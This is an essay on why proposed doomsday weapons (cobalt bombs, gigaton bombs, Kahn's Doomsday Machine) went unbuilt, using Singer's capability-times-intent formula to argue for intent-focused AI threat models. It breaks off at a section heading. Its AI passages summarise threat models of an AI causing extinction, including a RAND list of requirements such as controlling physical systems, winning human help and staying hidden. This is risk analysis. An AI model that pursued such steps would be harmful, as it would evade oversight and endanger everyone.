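# Why proposed doomsday weapons went unbuilt, and what that says about intent in AI threat models

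## Capability, intent and the ways extinction could come about

A doomsday weapon is a device or system whose use would probably kill all or nearly all humans. Physicists began to discuss such weapons publicly in 1950, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, and military strategists took up the idea during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build very large nuclear arsenals, and a few groups outside government have wanted to end civilisation. Yet as far as is publicly known, nobody has built a weapon intended to kill everyone.

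Proposed doomsday weapons may have gone unbuilt because nobody could build them, or because those who could did not want to or saw no use in a weapon that would kill its owner too. The reason matters for artificial intelligence because people who study its dangers work with threat models, which are structured accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and under which conditions. If the weapons went unbuilt mainly because nobody wanted to use them, there is a case for threat models that look harder at what an AI system is trying to do and focus less exclusively on what it is able to do.

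### Extinction and catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human, so even a catastrophe that killed almost everyone could fall far short of it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, writes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's more than eight billion people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

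No epidemic on record comes near that death rate worldwide. ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. In the review's worst case, which was regional, diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population. A worldwide death rate of 90 percent today would leave some 800 million people alive.

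Researchers define a "global catastrophe" as something far less severe than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population killed. "Existential risk" covers extinction but also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so an estimate of existential risk will normally be higher than an estimate of extinction risk. A weapon that killed 99.99 percent of people would surely count as a doomsday weapon, but it would cause extinction only if the survivors then died out.

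### Some nuclear vocabulary

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, draws much of its energy from joining light nuclei, and it needs a fission explosion to start it. Talk of doomsday weapons began with fusion bombs because, unlike fission bombs, they have no obvious practical limit on their power.

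Engineers express the energy of an explosion as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons, a megaton a million and a gigaton a billion. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so one megaton equals sixty to seventy of them. Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that falls back to the ground, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away.

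A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, usually with the aim of destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Retaliation is a counterattack with whatever weapons survive. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. Nuclear deterrence depends on a potential attacker believing that the other side would retaliate, even with its country in ruins and its leaders dead. Much of the history of doomsday machines grew out of doubts that such retaliation would come.

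An ordinary nuclear war, fought with existing weapons, would probably not end the species, though expert opinion about its effects varies widely. The main danger to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than 5 billion people, along with work by another team that expects less soot and milder effects, and judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues similarly concluded that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads were launched.

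### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer published a paper on disarmament with a line in it that analysts still repeat:

*Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Singer's proposal that states place their weapons in the custody of the United Nations went nowhere, but his formula caught on. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment* (2016), recalls it as a commonplace among defence analysts, few of whom seem to have known where it came from. The idea was older than Singer's paper. In *Rethinking Threat* (2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, Vandepeer found the same pairing of capability and intent in a British intelligence paper of 1947 and a CIA estimate of 1950, and traces of it in a 1936 American book on combat intelligence.

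Singer's contribution was to multiply capability by intent. An actor with enormous capability and no hostile intent therefore poses no threat, and neither does a hostile actor with no means to do harm. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, applied this to Britain and France. Each has submarine missiles that could burn several dozen American cities, but American warning officers spend no time on the possibility because they know that neither government intends to attack. Some writers add capability and intent instead, which would make the British missiles count as a threat even without hostile intent.

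Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 10 and multiplies them. A nuclear state with a capability of 10 and an intent of 1 gets the same score as a murderous cult with an intent of 10 and a capability of 1. But the two cases call for different precautions, and they would change in different ways. Arsenals take years to build or dismantle, whereas intent can shift with a change of leader. Greenhough observes that the Soviet Union's collapse reduced the Soviet threat to zero by removing the intent, not the capability. Zero is perhaps too low, because Russia kept the weapons and relations between the nuclear powers have since worsened.

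Analysts have used both terms in the formula loosely, so each needs a definition. Sherman Kent, an influential figure in American intelligence, complained that colleagues used "capability" for three separate things: a feasible course of action, raw strength, and a talent. Here capability means what an actor could bring about if it tried. Owning a weapon is only part of capability, since the owner must also be able to produce the effect in question with it.

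Intent is what an actor aims at, threatens or knowingly accepts. This needs to be broader than the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's definition, an aim or design to carry out a specified course of action, because much of nuclear strategy consists of conditional intentions, which are plans to do something only if a stated event occurs. A government that promises to retaliate may hope that it never has to. Australia's security service has defined intent as a subject's desire to cause harm together with its confidence that it can. On that definition, a group that wanted to kill everyone but believed it never could would score low on intent, even though what it lacked was the means. Desire and confidence are better kept separate in a study of why nobody built a doomsday weapon.

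Singer's two factors, capability and intent, are both estimates. Analysts can count missiles in satellite photographs, but they have to infer intent from speeches, ideology and the missiles themselves. Singer saw that each side's leaders would treat the other's military capability as evidence of hostile intent, because underestimating that intent could be fatal. The two estimates are then no longer independent. If estimated intent rises in proportion to the arsenal, doubling the arsenal quadruples the perceived threat, even if nobody's aims have changed.

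### Opportunity

Later analysts often add a third factor, opportunity. This means the circumstances that let an actor use a capability it already has, such as access to the target, time or a gap in the defences. Detectives have long used a similar trio of means, motive and opportunity, but Vandepeer points out that they mostly use it to find suspects after a crime, while intelligence analysts try to anticipate threats.

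*Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2019) estimates the likelihood of attacks on heart implants by combining scores for capacity, opportunity and motivation. In one scenario, attackers trained to enter private sites unnoticed score 2 for opportunity, and those without the training score 1. For motivation, one type of attacker scores 2 because the attack is an end in itself, and another scores 1 because it is only a means of spreading disorder. Someone who wants a particular harm for its own sake will presumably persist where someone who wants only its effects would switch to an easier method.

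Other frameworks leave out motive altogether. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the misuse of powerful AI models that anyone can download, describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The taxonomy is explicitly based on capacities that would help an adversary do harm, which explains the omission. This is a reasonable choice for a developer, who can influence how much help a model gives to strangers but has little influence over what they want. However, the profile does not distinguish a person who would use a weapon from someone with the same capacities who never would.

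### The gun and the person holding it

In a 2016 notice for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Phil Torres complained that scholars of human extinction had mostly studied the means of causing it and paid too little attention to the people who might use them. Torres asked readers to imagine someone pointing a gun at their head. They could study the gun's power and the speed of its bullets, but they would also want to know the person's motives and state of mind, and what might make them shoot.

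*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies capable of wiping out its inhabitants, who are peaceable and compassionate. The other has a single such technology and a warlike population. Torres thinks it would be wrong to call the first world more dangerous on the basis of its tools alone, because a tool needs an agent to use it. But the peaceable world is safe only from deliberate destruction, and Torres grants that its inhabitants might still destroy themselves through error. This is a significant exception because they have so many such technologies.

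### Four relations to extinction

Torres's division between "terror" and "error" is too coarse for the history of doomsday weapons. An actor can relate to human extinction in at least four ways. It can want extinction, threaten it to influence others' behavior, knowingly accept it as a side effect of pursuing another goal, or cause it by accident, without having knowingly accepted that outcome.

Fewer actors want human extinction than one might expect. Torres imagines a future in which every person on Earth has access to a doomsday button, and asks who would press it. The person would have to want everyone else dead, which Torres calls being omnicidal, and also place no value on their own survival. Most states and political terrorists don't meet these conditions, because they want to change the world and want themselves or their people to live in it afterwards. Threatening extinction requires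 much less, since a government can threaten an outcome it dreads.

Four cases test the distinctions. The physicist Leo Szilard described the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical weapon, in 1950 as a warning about where hydrogen bombs might lead. It fits none of the four relations, because Szilard had no wish to use one or threaten to use one. The Doomsday Machine, which the strategist Herman Kahn imagined as a device that would destroy humanity automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line, is a clear case of threatening. With the Dead Hand, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders, the Soviet Union threatened an enemy and accepted whatever followed for everyone else. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, comes nearest to wanting extinction, although according to ÓhÉigeartaigh it aimed to spare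 its own several thousand members.

That exemption matters because, by Vermeer's estimate, several thousand people are about enough to continue the species. Even the most murderous of these ambitions was therefore, strictly speaking, to cause a catastrophe rather than extinction.

Singer's formula works least well for accidents and side effects, because it gives a threat of zero whenever intent is zero, however dangerous the actor's mistakes might be. Vandepeer cites several critics of the assumption that large events reflect somebody's purpose. One argued that the CIA had misread the last years of the Soviet Union by studying Mikhail Gorbachev's intentions, when the collapse came from forces that no Soviet leader controlled.

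Researchers disagree about the potential for accidental extinction, partly because they are considering different cases. Torres believes that, once sufficiently powerful tools exist, far more people could cause extinction by mistake than would do so on purpose. Vermeer, whose team examined particular ways an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. They would take sustained effort against people trying to survive.

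The RAND team set out to ask only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Yet its list of what an AI would need begins with intent, in the form of an objective to cause extinction. The AI would also need control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep going without human support. According to Vermeer, lacking any one of these requirements would defeat the attempt, so they combine as in Singer's multiplication, but with more factors.

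The requirement that an AI have the objective of causing extinction is the most open to challenge. Torres argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be more likely to destroy humanity because people were in the way of some unrelated goal, and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise says extinction could result from an AI's indifference to human survival. Vermeer's condition could still hold if killing people became a step towards the other goal, but not if the deaths were a by-product the system never aimed at, in which case a search for hostile motives would find nothing.

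In AI research, the terms closest to intent are goal-directedness and propensity. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its capabilities to bring about a particular outcome. Propensity is how a system tends to behave when it is free to choose, as distinct from what it can do. A system can have either without hating anyone or having wishes in the human sense.

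## Cobalt bombs and gigaton bombs: whether they would have worked and who wanted them

Scientists and officials discussed two main ways a hydrogen bomb might become a doomsday weapon. One was to alter the bomb so that it produced far more lasting fallout. Such a weapon is called a salted bomb, from the phrase "salting the earth", and the cobalt bomb is the best-known version. The other was to make the bomb enormous, with a yield of a gigaton or more.

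No public record shows that any government built either weapon. There are at least four possible reasons. The bombs might not have had the effect people feared, armed forces had little use for them, scientists and the public objected, and a 1963 treaty banned the tests that designers of the largest bombs would have wanted. All four played some part, though not equally, and some officials kept asking for very large bombs despite them.

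### Szilard's warning

At the end of January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered full-speed work on the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February the physicists Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harrison Brown discussed the decision on the *University of Chicago Round Table*, an NBC radio programme. Szilard had suggested the discussion because Truman had said that the country would make hydrogen bombs but had not explained what they were. The university published the conversation as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

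Bethe said that if countries exploded enough ordinary hydrogen bombs, the radioactivity might make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number. He worried instead that designers could deliberately alter a hydrogen bomb to make it much more radioactive, and he had calculated that enough of these bombs would kill everyone on Earth.

Brown concluded that it would be easier to kill all the people in the world than just some of them, which he called ironical. Szilard agreed, because nobody knew how to confine the radioactivity to one country, a serious drawback in a weapon of war. Szilard asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth, and could suggest only that a government might find the threat useful.

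Albert Einstein had given a warning similar to Szilard's two weeks earlier, saying that the hydrogen bomb, if it worked, would make it technically possible to annihilate all life. The broadcast annoyed David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of developing American nuclear weapons. In a speech on 1 March, Lilienthal attacked "oracles of annihilation" and a "new cult of doom", and complained that the four scientists might have given the Soviet Union ideas.

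The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (1950) printed Lilienthal's attack with Szilard's reply. Szilard pointed out that Lilienthal had called the scientists' statements frightening but had not called them untrue. He agreed that scaring people served no purpose in itself, but if the house was on fire, he opposed keeping it secret from the occupants.

In the reply, Szilard also predicted that governments would find salted bombs more tempting the harder it was to deliver large hydrogen bombs to particular targets. Delivery became much easier over the next two decades, as both superpowers built long-range missiles. A government that wanted to destroy an enemy's cities could aim at them, which presumably weakened the temptation.

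### Would a cobalt bomb have killed everyone?

Other physicists doubted Szilard's claim within days of the broadcast. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that equally well-informed colleagues had reacted with astonishment or distaste. They said nobody knew accurately how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work. They also thought fallout spread across a continent would be too thin to do much harm, and that killing the world's population would require an improbably large amount of material. Some critics also accused the alarmists of helping to frighten Americans into dangerous concessions to the Soviet Union.

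On 4 March 1950, the popular science magazine Science News ran the headline *H-Bomb Is Not End of Life*. The physicist Robert Bacher was more careful that May in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950). He accepted that some of the frightening statements described physical possibilities, but considered the events too improbable to deserve serious attention for the time being. His objection differs from Time's. An event can be physically possible but still very unlikely because nobody has a reason to cause it.

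James Arnold, a scientist at the University of Chicago, checked the claim in detail and published the result in the *Bulletin* in October 1950. A newspaper summary, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, gives his main conclusions. Arnold thought it might be possible to make a bomb that came close to killing everyone in the world, but it would cost at least 4 to 40 billion dollars and take perhaps five or ten years. He saw no "immediate danger" that anyone would make it, because the burden would be so great. He also doubted that it could kill every last person, so the headline went further than he did.

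By Arnold's estimate, a cobalt bomb might have been a doomsday weapon but would probably not have caused extinction. But Arnold was writing two years before the first test of a true hydrogen bomb, when scientists knew little about how fallout behaved, and his cost estimates span a factor of ten.

A superpower might have been able to afford the bomb if its leaders had badly wanted it. In the broadcast Szilard had expected general American defence spending to reach 25 billion dollars a year. At 40 billion dollars over ten years, the bomb would have taken 4 billion a year, about a sixth of that budget. This would have been a very heavy burden, and the true cost might have been higher, because Arnold gave minimum figures. Arnold himself called it "an ominous circumstance" that existing technology came so close to a practicable method of self-destruction.

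Doubt about their effect is therefore a weak explanation for why cobalt bombs weren't built. There was good reason to think that some people would survive, but much less reason to doubt that the weapon would cause a catastrophe. There is no sign that a government wanted such a weapon and gave it up because a few people might live through it.

### What governments did with the idea

The public record contains little evidence of official interest in salted bombs, and nobody is known to have tested one. British scientists used cobalt in a small nuclear test at Maralinga, South Australia, in September 1957, but only as a tracer to help measure the explosion's yield, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear tests at Maralinga*. *Operations Buffalo and Antler*, from the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs, notes that some of the cobalt pellets were found by accident after the tests and flown back to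 Britain in lead containers.

The record has gaps, however. *A weapon too far* (King, 2022), a history of British research on radioactive weapons, mentions that the authorities had recently withdrawn hundreds of files on atomic history from the National Archives, including later material on the cobalt bomb. So British files did cover the subject, but historians cannot currently tell how far any official interest went.

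More evidence survives about radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Their history shows what happened when armed forces considered radioactivity as a means of attack, though they are not doomsday weapons. Britain studied them from 1940 to 1955. King says it abandoned them because of technical difficulties, cost, public and political aversion, competition from other weapons, and resistance from some of the scientists. During the war, British officials saw an advantage in a weapon that might force the enemy to evacuate an industrial area without killing large numbers of people at once. Their aim was limited and military, although they gave little thought to the long-term health effects on the people there.

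The American and Soviet programmes ended for similar reasons. Security researchers Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, interviewed by Morgan Kaplan for *Death Dust*, found that the weapons were hard to produce and maintain and came to look less useful than chemical and nuclear ones. Neither country was much worried about the other's programme, either. The American programme apparently ended by about 1954, and CBS News reports that this was at least partly because the Defense Department thought nuclear weapons were better.

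The Soviet programme had senior advocates with no American equivalent. By 1958 they were gone, and the programme faded. Like the gigaton bomb, a weapon without a clear military purpose seems to have depended heavily on a few enthusiasts.

### Teller's gigaton bombs

The physicist Edward Teller had been obsessed with the hydrogen bomb since 1942. According to an anecdote in *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Teller kept a wartime list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The delivery method listed for the largest weapon was "Backyard". A colleague explained that the bomb would probably kill everyone on Earth, so there was no use moving it anywhere.

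By October 1944, researchers at Los Alamos were making calculations about 100-megaton hydrogen bombs. The first American test of a workable design, in 1952, yielded 10 megatons. The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. It produced more fallout than the scientists expected, and the authorities had to evacuate inhabited atolls downwind.

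Only four months later Teller told the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, about "the possibility of much bigger bangs". *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), Wellerstein's history of very large bombs, recounts that Teller's laboratory at Livermore in California was working on two designs. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons, and Sundial would yield 10,000, about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

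Most of Teller's testimony remains secret, but the minutes record what the advisers said after he left. The idea of a 10,000-megaton bomb shocked one of them, Whitman, who said it would contaminate the Earth. Another, Fisk, wanted to know how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it. The chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, thought the talk was "an advertising stunt" and not to be taken too seriously.

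Rabi had some grounds for suspicion. Livermore was a new laboratory with a poor record, and a gigaton bomb was one way for it to stand out. Its one hydrogen bomb in that spring's tests had been a dud, and the AEC had cancelled another built on the same principle. At the same meeting Norris Bradbury, director of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, argued that the large end of the range was already well covered. He saw little need for anything bigger if the country could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver, and he wanted new work to concentrate on smaller weapons.

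But it was more than a stunt, since Livermore had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956. A scientist who had known Teller well told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb "until the next enthusiasm took over". The test never took place. Wellerstein obtained a few of the reports in 2015, but censors had removed nearly every word apart from the dates and report numbers, so it is hard to establish why the work ended.

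It is uncertain whether Sundial would have been a doomsday weapon. A 1963 study suggested that a bomb of that size, exploded high above the ground, could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, about the size of France. That would be an immense disaster, but nowhere near the end of humanity. The advisers feared contamination more, but Wellerstein's history gives no published estimate of how far it would have spread or how many people it would have killed. The ordinary rules for predicting blast also fail at such yields, because the explosion would in effect blow a hole in the atmosphere.

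### What the Air Force wanted

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, asked for something smaller than Gnomon but much larger than any weapon it had. In 1957 its commander, General Thomas Power, made a 60-megaton bomb the command's top priority. SAC was interested in the bomb's power to destroy cities, but also wanted it for attacking command bunkers deep inside mountains, which only a very large explosion seemed likely to break open.

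SAC expected to test the bomb in 1958, but President Dwight Eisenhower had limited the combined yield of that year's tests to 15 megatons, which ruled out the test. Livermore assured SAC that it could supply the weapon without one, but SAC never got it. The largest bomb the United States ever deployed, the Mark 41, had a yield of about 25 megatons.

In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Air Force's chief of staff asked the AEC to study bombs of between 100 and 1,000 megatons. The Air Staff, the service's headquarters planners, concluded that using a 1,000-megaton bomb "might be feasible but not desirable", because the lethal radioactivity might not stay within the enemy state's borders and even a test might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force Council postponed taking a position.

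This is probably the clearest statement by a potential user of why a gigaton bomb was unattractive. The planners objected that it would harm people they did not want to harm, perhaps including their own side. Brown and Szilard had identified the same problem with salted bombs nine years earlier. The planners did not think the weapon was beyond American science, and nothing in the published summary suggests that they found it abhorrent.

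### Why ten times the bomb is not ten times as useful

Critics of very large bombs also had an argument from physics. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which the blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield:

*Damage distance ∝ yield^(1/3)*

Bethe had used this rule in the 1950 broadcast, when he said that a bomb a thousand times more powerful would extend the range of destruction tenfold. Wellerstein gives figures for the sizes that governments were debating in 1961. A 10-megaton bomb might do medium damage out to 9.4 miles (15 kilometres), and a 100-megaton bomb out to only 20.3 miles (33 kilometres). Ten times the yield gives 2.15 times the distance, because 2.15 is the cube root of ten.

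A 100-megaton bomb would damage between four and five times as much ground as a 10-megaton bomb. Wellerstein concludes that it is only a little more than twice as damaging, which is true of the distance the damage reaches, but area grows with the square of distance. The larger bomb still damages less ground for its weight, because a bomb's weight rises roughly in line with its yield. Ten 10-megaton bombs would weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb and could damage more than twice as much ground in total. They could also go to ten different places, on aircraft or missiles able to carry them.

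The rule does not settle every case. As yields increase, the reach of heat grows faster than that of blast, and the total area of damage does not matter when the target is a single bunker under a mountain. The rule also does not apply to contamination, the danger that had most alarmed Teller's advisers. The rule explains why a commander with a list of cities and airfields would prefer many smaller bombs. The efficiency of blast would matter much less to somebody who wanted to kill everyone, because that person would not be working from such a list.

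### The Soviet test and the American reaction

Some Soviet officials also wanted bigger bombs. In late 1955 Avraamiy Zavenyagin, a KGB general and minister of the nuclear programme, proposed a bomb of many tens of megatons, and scientists had one ready to test by the autumn of 1956. Officials postponed the test because they could not predict the blast and fallout well enough. Zavenyagin died on the last day of that year. The government put the project into storage a few months later and in 1958 decided to dismantle the bomb, keeping only its huge outer casing.

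The idea returned in July 1961, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told nuclear scientists that testing would resume after a pause of almost three years. Somebody at the meeting apparently suggested a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev reportedly said that it should "hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles". He was confronting the West over Berlin and had very few missiles that could reach the United States, so the bomb was useful to him mainly as a display.

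On 30 October 1961 a Soviet aircraft dropped the bomb now known as the Tsar Bomba over Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. It produced the largest human-made explosion to date. The designers had reduced its yield from 100 megatons to 50, which also cut the fallout. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge, was uneasy about deaths from testing. He had earlier estimated that a 100-megaton test would cause some 660,000 premature deaths worldwide over 8,000 years. He hoped that a record-setting test might be the last one in the atmosphere.

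The White House said the Soviet test was political rather than military, and that the United States had concluded several years before that such weapons "would not provide an essential military capability". American officials were less dismissive in private. Before the test, the AEC asked its laboratories what it would take to build a 100-megaton bomb. A group of Livermore scientists recommended re-examining the possible military use of yields from 50 to 1,000 megatons.

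In early 1962, a scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, wrote drily that the Soviet test had led people to think such bombs must have a good use they had overlooked. The military would "feel good" with a few in the stockpile, the scientist wrote, "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

The interest became official policy for a time. In March 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set a formal requirement for a very high-yield bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. The Defense Department wanted the largest yield a B-52 could carry, developed without further nuclear tests. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, reported that the laboratories could produce a bomb of 50 megatons, or perhaps up to 65, and have the first ready in 1966. Seaborg seemed in no hurry and insisted that the president take part in the decision.

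Generals, laboratory scientists and a defense secretary all asked for a superbomb at some point, which is the best evidence against the idea that nobody built one because nobody wanted one. In 1962 some of them wanted it before they had found a use for it. Rivalry was enough of a motive, since the other side had a large bomb and they did not. Their requests do not amount to a wish for human extinction, though, because the formal requirement was for a bomb perhaps two or three times as powerful as one already in service. The studies of gigaton yields came closer to a doomsday weapon, but they never led to a request for a bomb.

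### Moral and public objections

Scientists had raised moral objections from the start. In October 1949 Rabi and Enrico Fermi, another of the AEC's advisers, urged the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide". Truman went ahead three months later. In the broadcast that followed, Szilard said that scientists were generally uneasy, because they agreed that they could not trust Russia but also wondered how far they could trust themselves. He pointed out that in 1939 Americans had agreed it was wrong to bomb cities, and that by 1945 their own air force was burning them.

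The plan for a 60-megaton bomb met a similar protest. In 1957 Thomas Murray, a member of the AEC, appealed directly to Eisenhower and asked whether such a powerful weapon was consistent with moral law on the moderate and discriminate use of force. Eisenhower ordered a study, and the Pentagon and the AEC concluded that developing the bomb was probably "not appropriate", largely because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad. They rejected Murray's moral argument, saying that large weapons raised the same moral issues as any other weapon of mass destruction.

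So the moral appeal had an effect, but mainly because other people might share it. The public was already worried about fallout. In June 1955, the British MP Philip Noel-Baker asked the prime minister about evidence that countries could now make bombs "of almost limitless size" at relatively low cost, and called for a suspension of hydrogen bomb tests while disarmament talks continued (Hansard, 1955). A few days before the Soviet test of 1961, the United Nations passed a resolution appealing to Moscow not to hold it, but Khrushchev ignored the appeal.

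Public opinion constrained the United States more after the country had condemned the Soviet bomb. In May 1963 William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, learned that the AEC was studying very high-yield weapons. He warned Seaborg that the news would damage the American negotiating position if it got out. Around the same time, a new rule barred the AEC from developing weapons too large to fit inside existing aircraft. Wellerstein suspects the rule was meant to avoid awkward speculation.

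Wellerstein doubts that moral revulsion was decisive for either superpower. He thinks they gave up the largest bombs because these were harder to use and because they symbolised the absurdity of the arms race in a way that thousands of smaller bombs did not. The size of the American arsenal supports him. The United States never built Sundial, its proposed 10,000-megaton bomb, but its stockpile of smaller bombs had a combined yield of some 20,000 megatons at its peak in 1960.

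### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests could continue, but only at fairly low yields, because the fireball has to stay buried. A 50-megaton explosion produces a fireball with a radius of about three miles, and the world's deepest mine is two and a half miles deep. The AEC advised the White House and Congress that underground tests could improve most of the arsenal, and that very high yields were the only area where it would learn little from them.

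Wellerstein describes the decision as a choice between superbombs and the treaty. That is right for new designs, but perhaps too strong for the bomb that McNamara had requested, since the March requirement was meant to avoid further tests. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general, told President John F. Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb but would accept the AEC's assurance that it could develop a 50-megaton one without testing. The United States could therefore have built the smaller bomb even after signing the treaty. That it did not suggests the bomb had never mattered very much to it.

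McNamara's change of position also supports this. He set the requirement in March 1963, but later that year he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in very high yields. He argued that larger numbers of smaller weapons could do more damage, and that the treaty was worth more than anything the country could gain from multi-megaton tests. He may only have been defending a decision that Kennedy had already made. The Defense Department still privately believed that very large bombs were "significantly superior" against deep bunkers.

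The work therefore took years to end. The government wanted to be ready in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and by 1964 the AEC was preparing to test a device of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of an order. McGeorge Bundy, a White House adviser, asked President Lyndon Johnson whether this was necessary, especially since the Defense Department had set aside no money for the tests. Somebody wrote on the memorandum, "My guess is we could go slower on this." The preparations continued anyway, and crews practised with enormous empty bomb casings for about a decade.

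The Soviet Union never broke the treaty. Missiles carrying several smaller warheads, each with its own target, became the core of the American arsenal, and the military case for a single giant bomb weakened every year. In 1976 Sandia gave the special transporter it had used to move one of the casings to NASA, which used it to load parachute test equipment for the Space Shuttle.

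## The Doomsday Machine as a threat: Kahn's argument and the objections to it

In the 1950 broadcast by Bethe and colleagues, Leo Szilard asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth, and answered with a hypothetical war. The United States has been fighting Russia for ten years and is about to win. The Russians announce that if the Americans invade Europe or drop atomic bombs on them, they will set off their hydrogen bombs and kill everyone. Szilard did not think the Americans could go forward after such a threat, so Russia would be invincible. America would be too if it prepared the same bombs.

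Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would kill everyone on Earth rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he did not know whether the Russians or his own country would. But he thought both might threaten to do it, and he asked who would risk ignoring such a threat.

Szilard's threat could therefore work even if the side making it would never carry it out, as long as the enemy could not be sure of that. Its weakness, as Brown had seen, is that a country on the edge of defeat would lose far more by killing everyone than by surrendering, and the enemy knows this. The Americans could keep advancing if they were confident that the Russians would back down at the last moment.

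### Kahn's machine

Ten years later Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, described a doomsday machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that the United States could build, for 10 billion dollars, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders would put it out of an enemy's reach and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device without human approval, so nobody could decide against it at the last moment.

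Kahn called the machine entirely hypothetical and almost a caricature. He was mocking the belief, common at the time, that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) later parodied the idea, and many people came to think Kahn had wanted such a machine. The Linda Hall Library points out that he considered it and then rejected it.

Kahn divided deterrence into three types. Type I deters a direct attack on the United States, Type II deters severe aggression against somebody else, and Type III deters minor provocations. The basic machine serves only Type I. He imagined a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine for the other two, with a computer that had extensive information about world affairs. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

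But the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. Kahn expected the first paragraph of each code to forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine, so finishing the second machine would set off the first.

Kahn's remaining variant, the Homicide Pact Machine, would not kill everyone. Each side would arrange to destroy the other automatically after an attack, and neither would buy effective protection for its own people. Kahn thought this better for neutral countries. He noticed that practical men preferred it for the odder reason that the enemy, rather than their own equipment, would kill them. He considered the pact dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

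### Six tests of a deterrent

According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is clearly frightening. It is inexorable because an attacker could not prevent retaliation by killing the president or destroying the bombers on the ground. It is persuasive because a Soviet leader would not have to guess whether an American president had the nerve to retaliate.

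Kahn also expected a low risk of accidents, except from coding errors, but he may have been too optimistic. The five-bomb threshold would keep a single stray explosion from triggering the machine, but nobody could test the whole system, and a serious mistake would leave no chance to correct it.

The machine's price counts both for and against it. Ten billion dollars might be a bargain for a country that could then stop worrying about defence. But Kahn also found the expense reassuring. In passages that Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* collects, he says he found it disquieting that more than a few scientists and engineers seemed attracted to the idea. He thought they were unlikely to get such an expensive project started, because officials would examine the budget and ask questions that would end it. A machine cheap enough for a laboratory to fund on its own would not have faced that review.

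The machine fails the sixth test, control, and for Kahn this outweighed its success on the others.

### The case against building it

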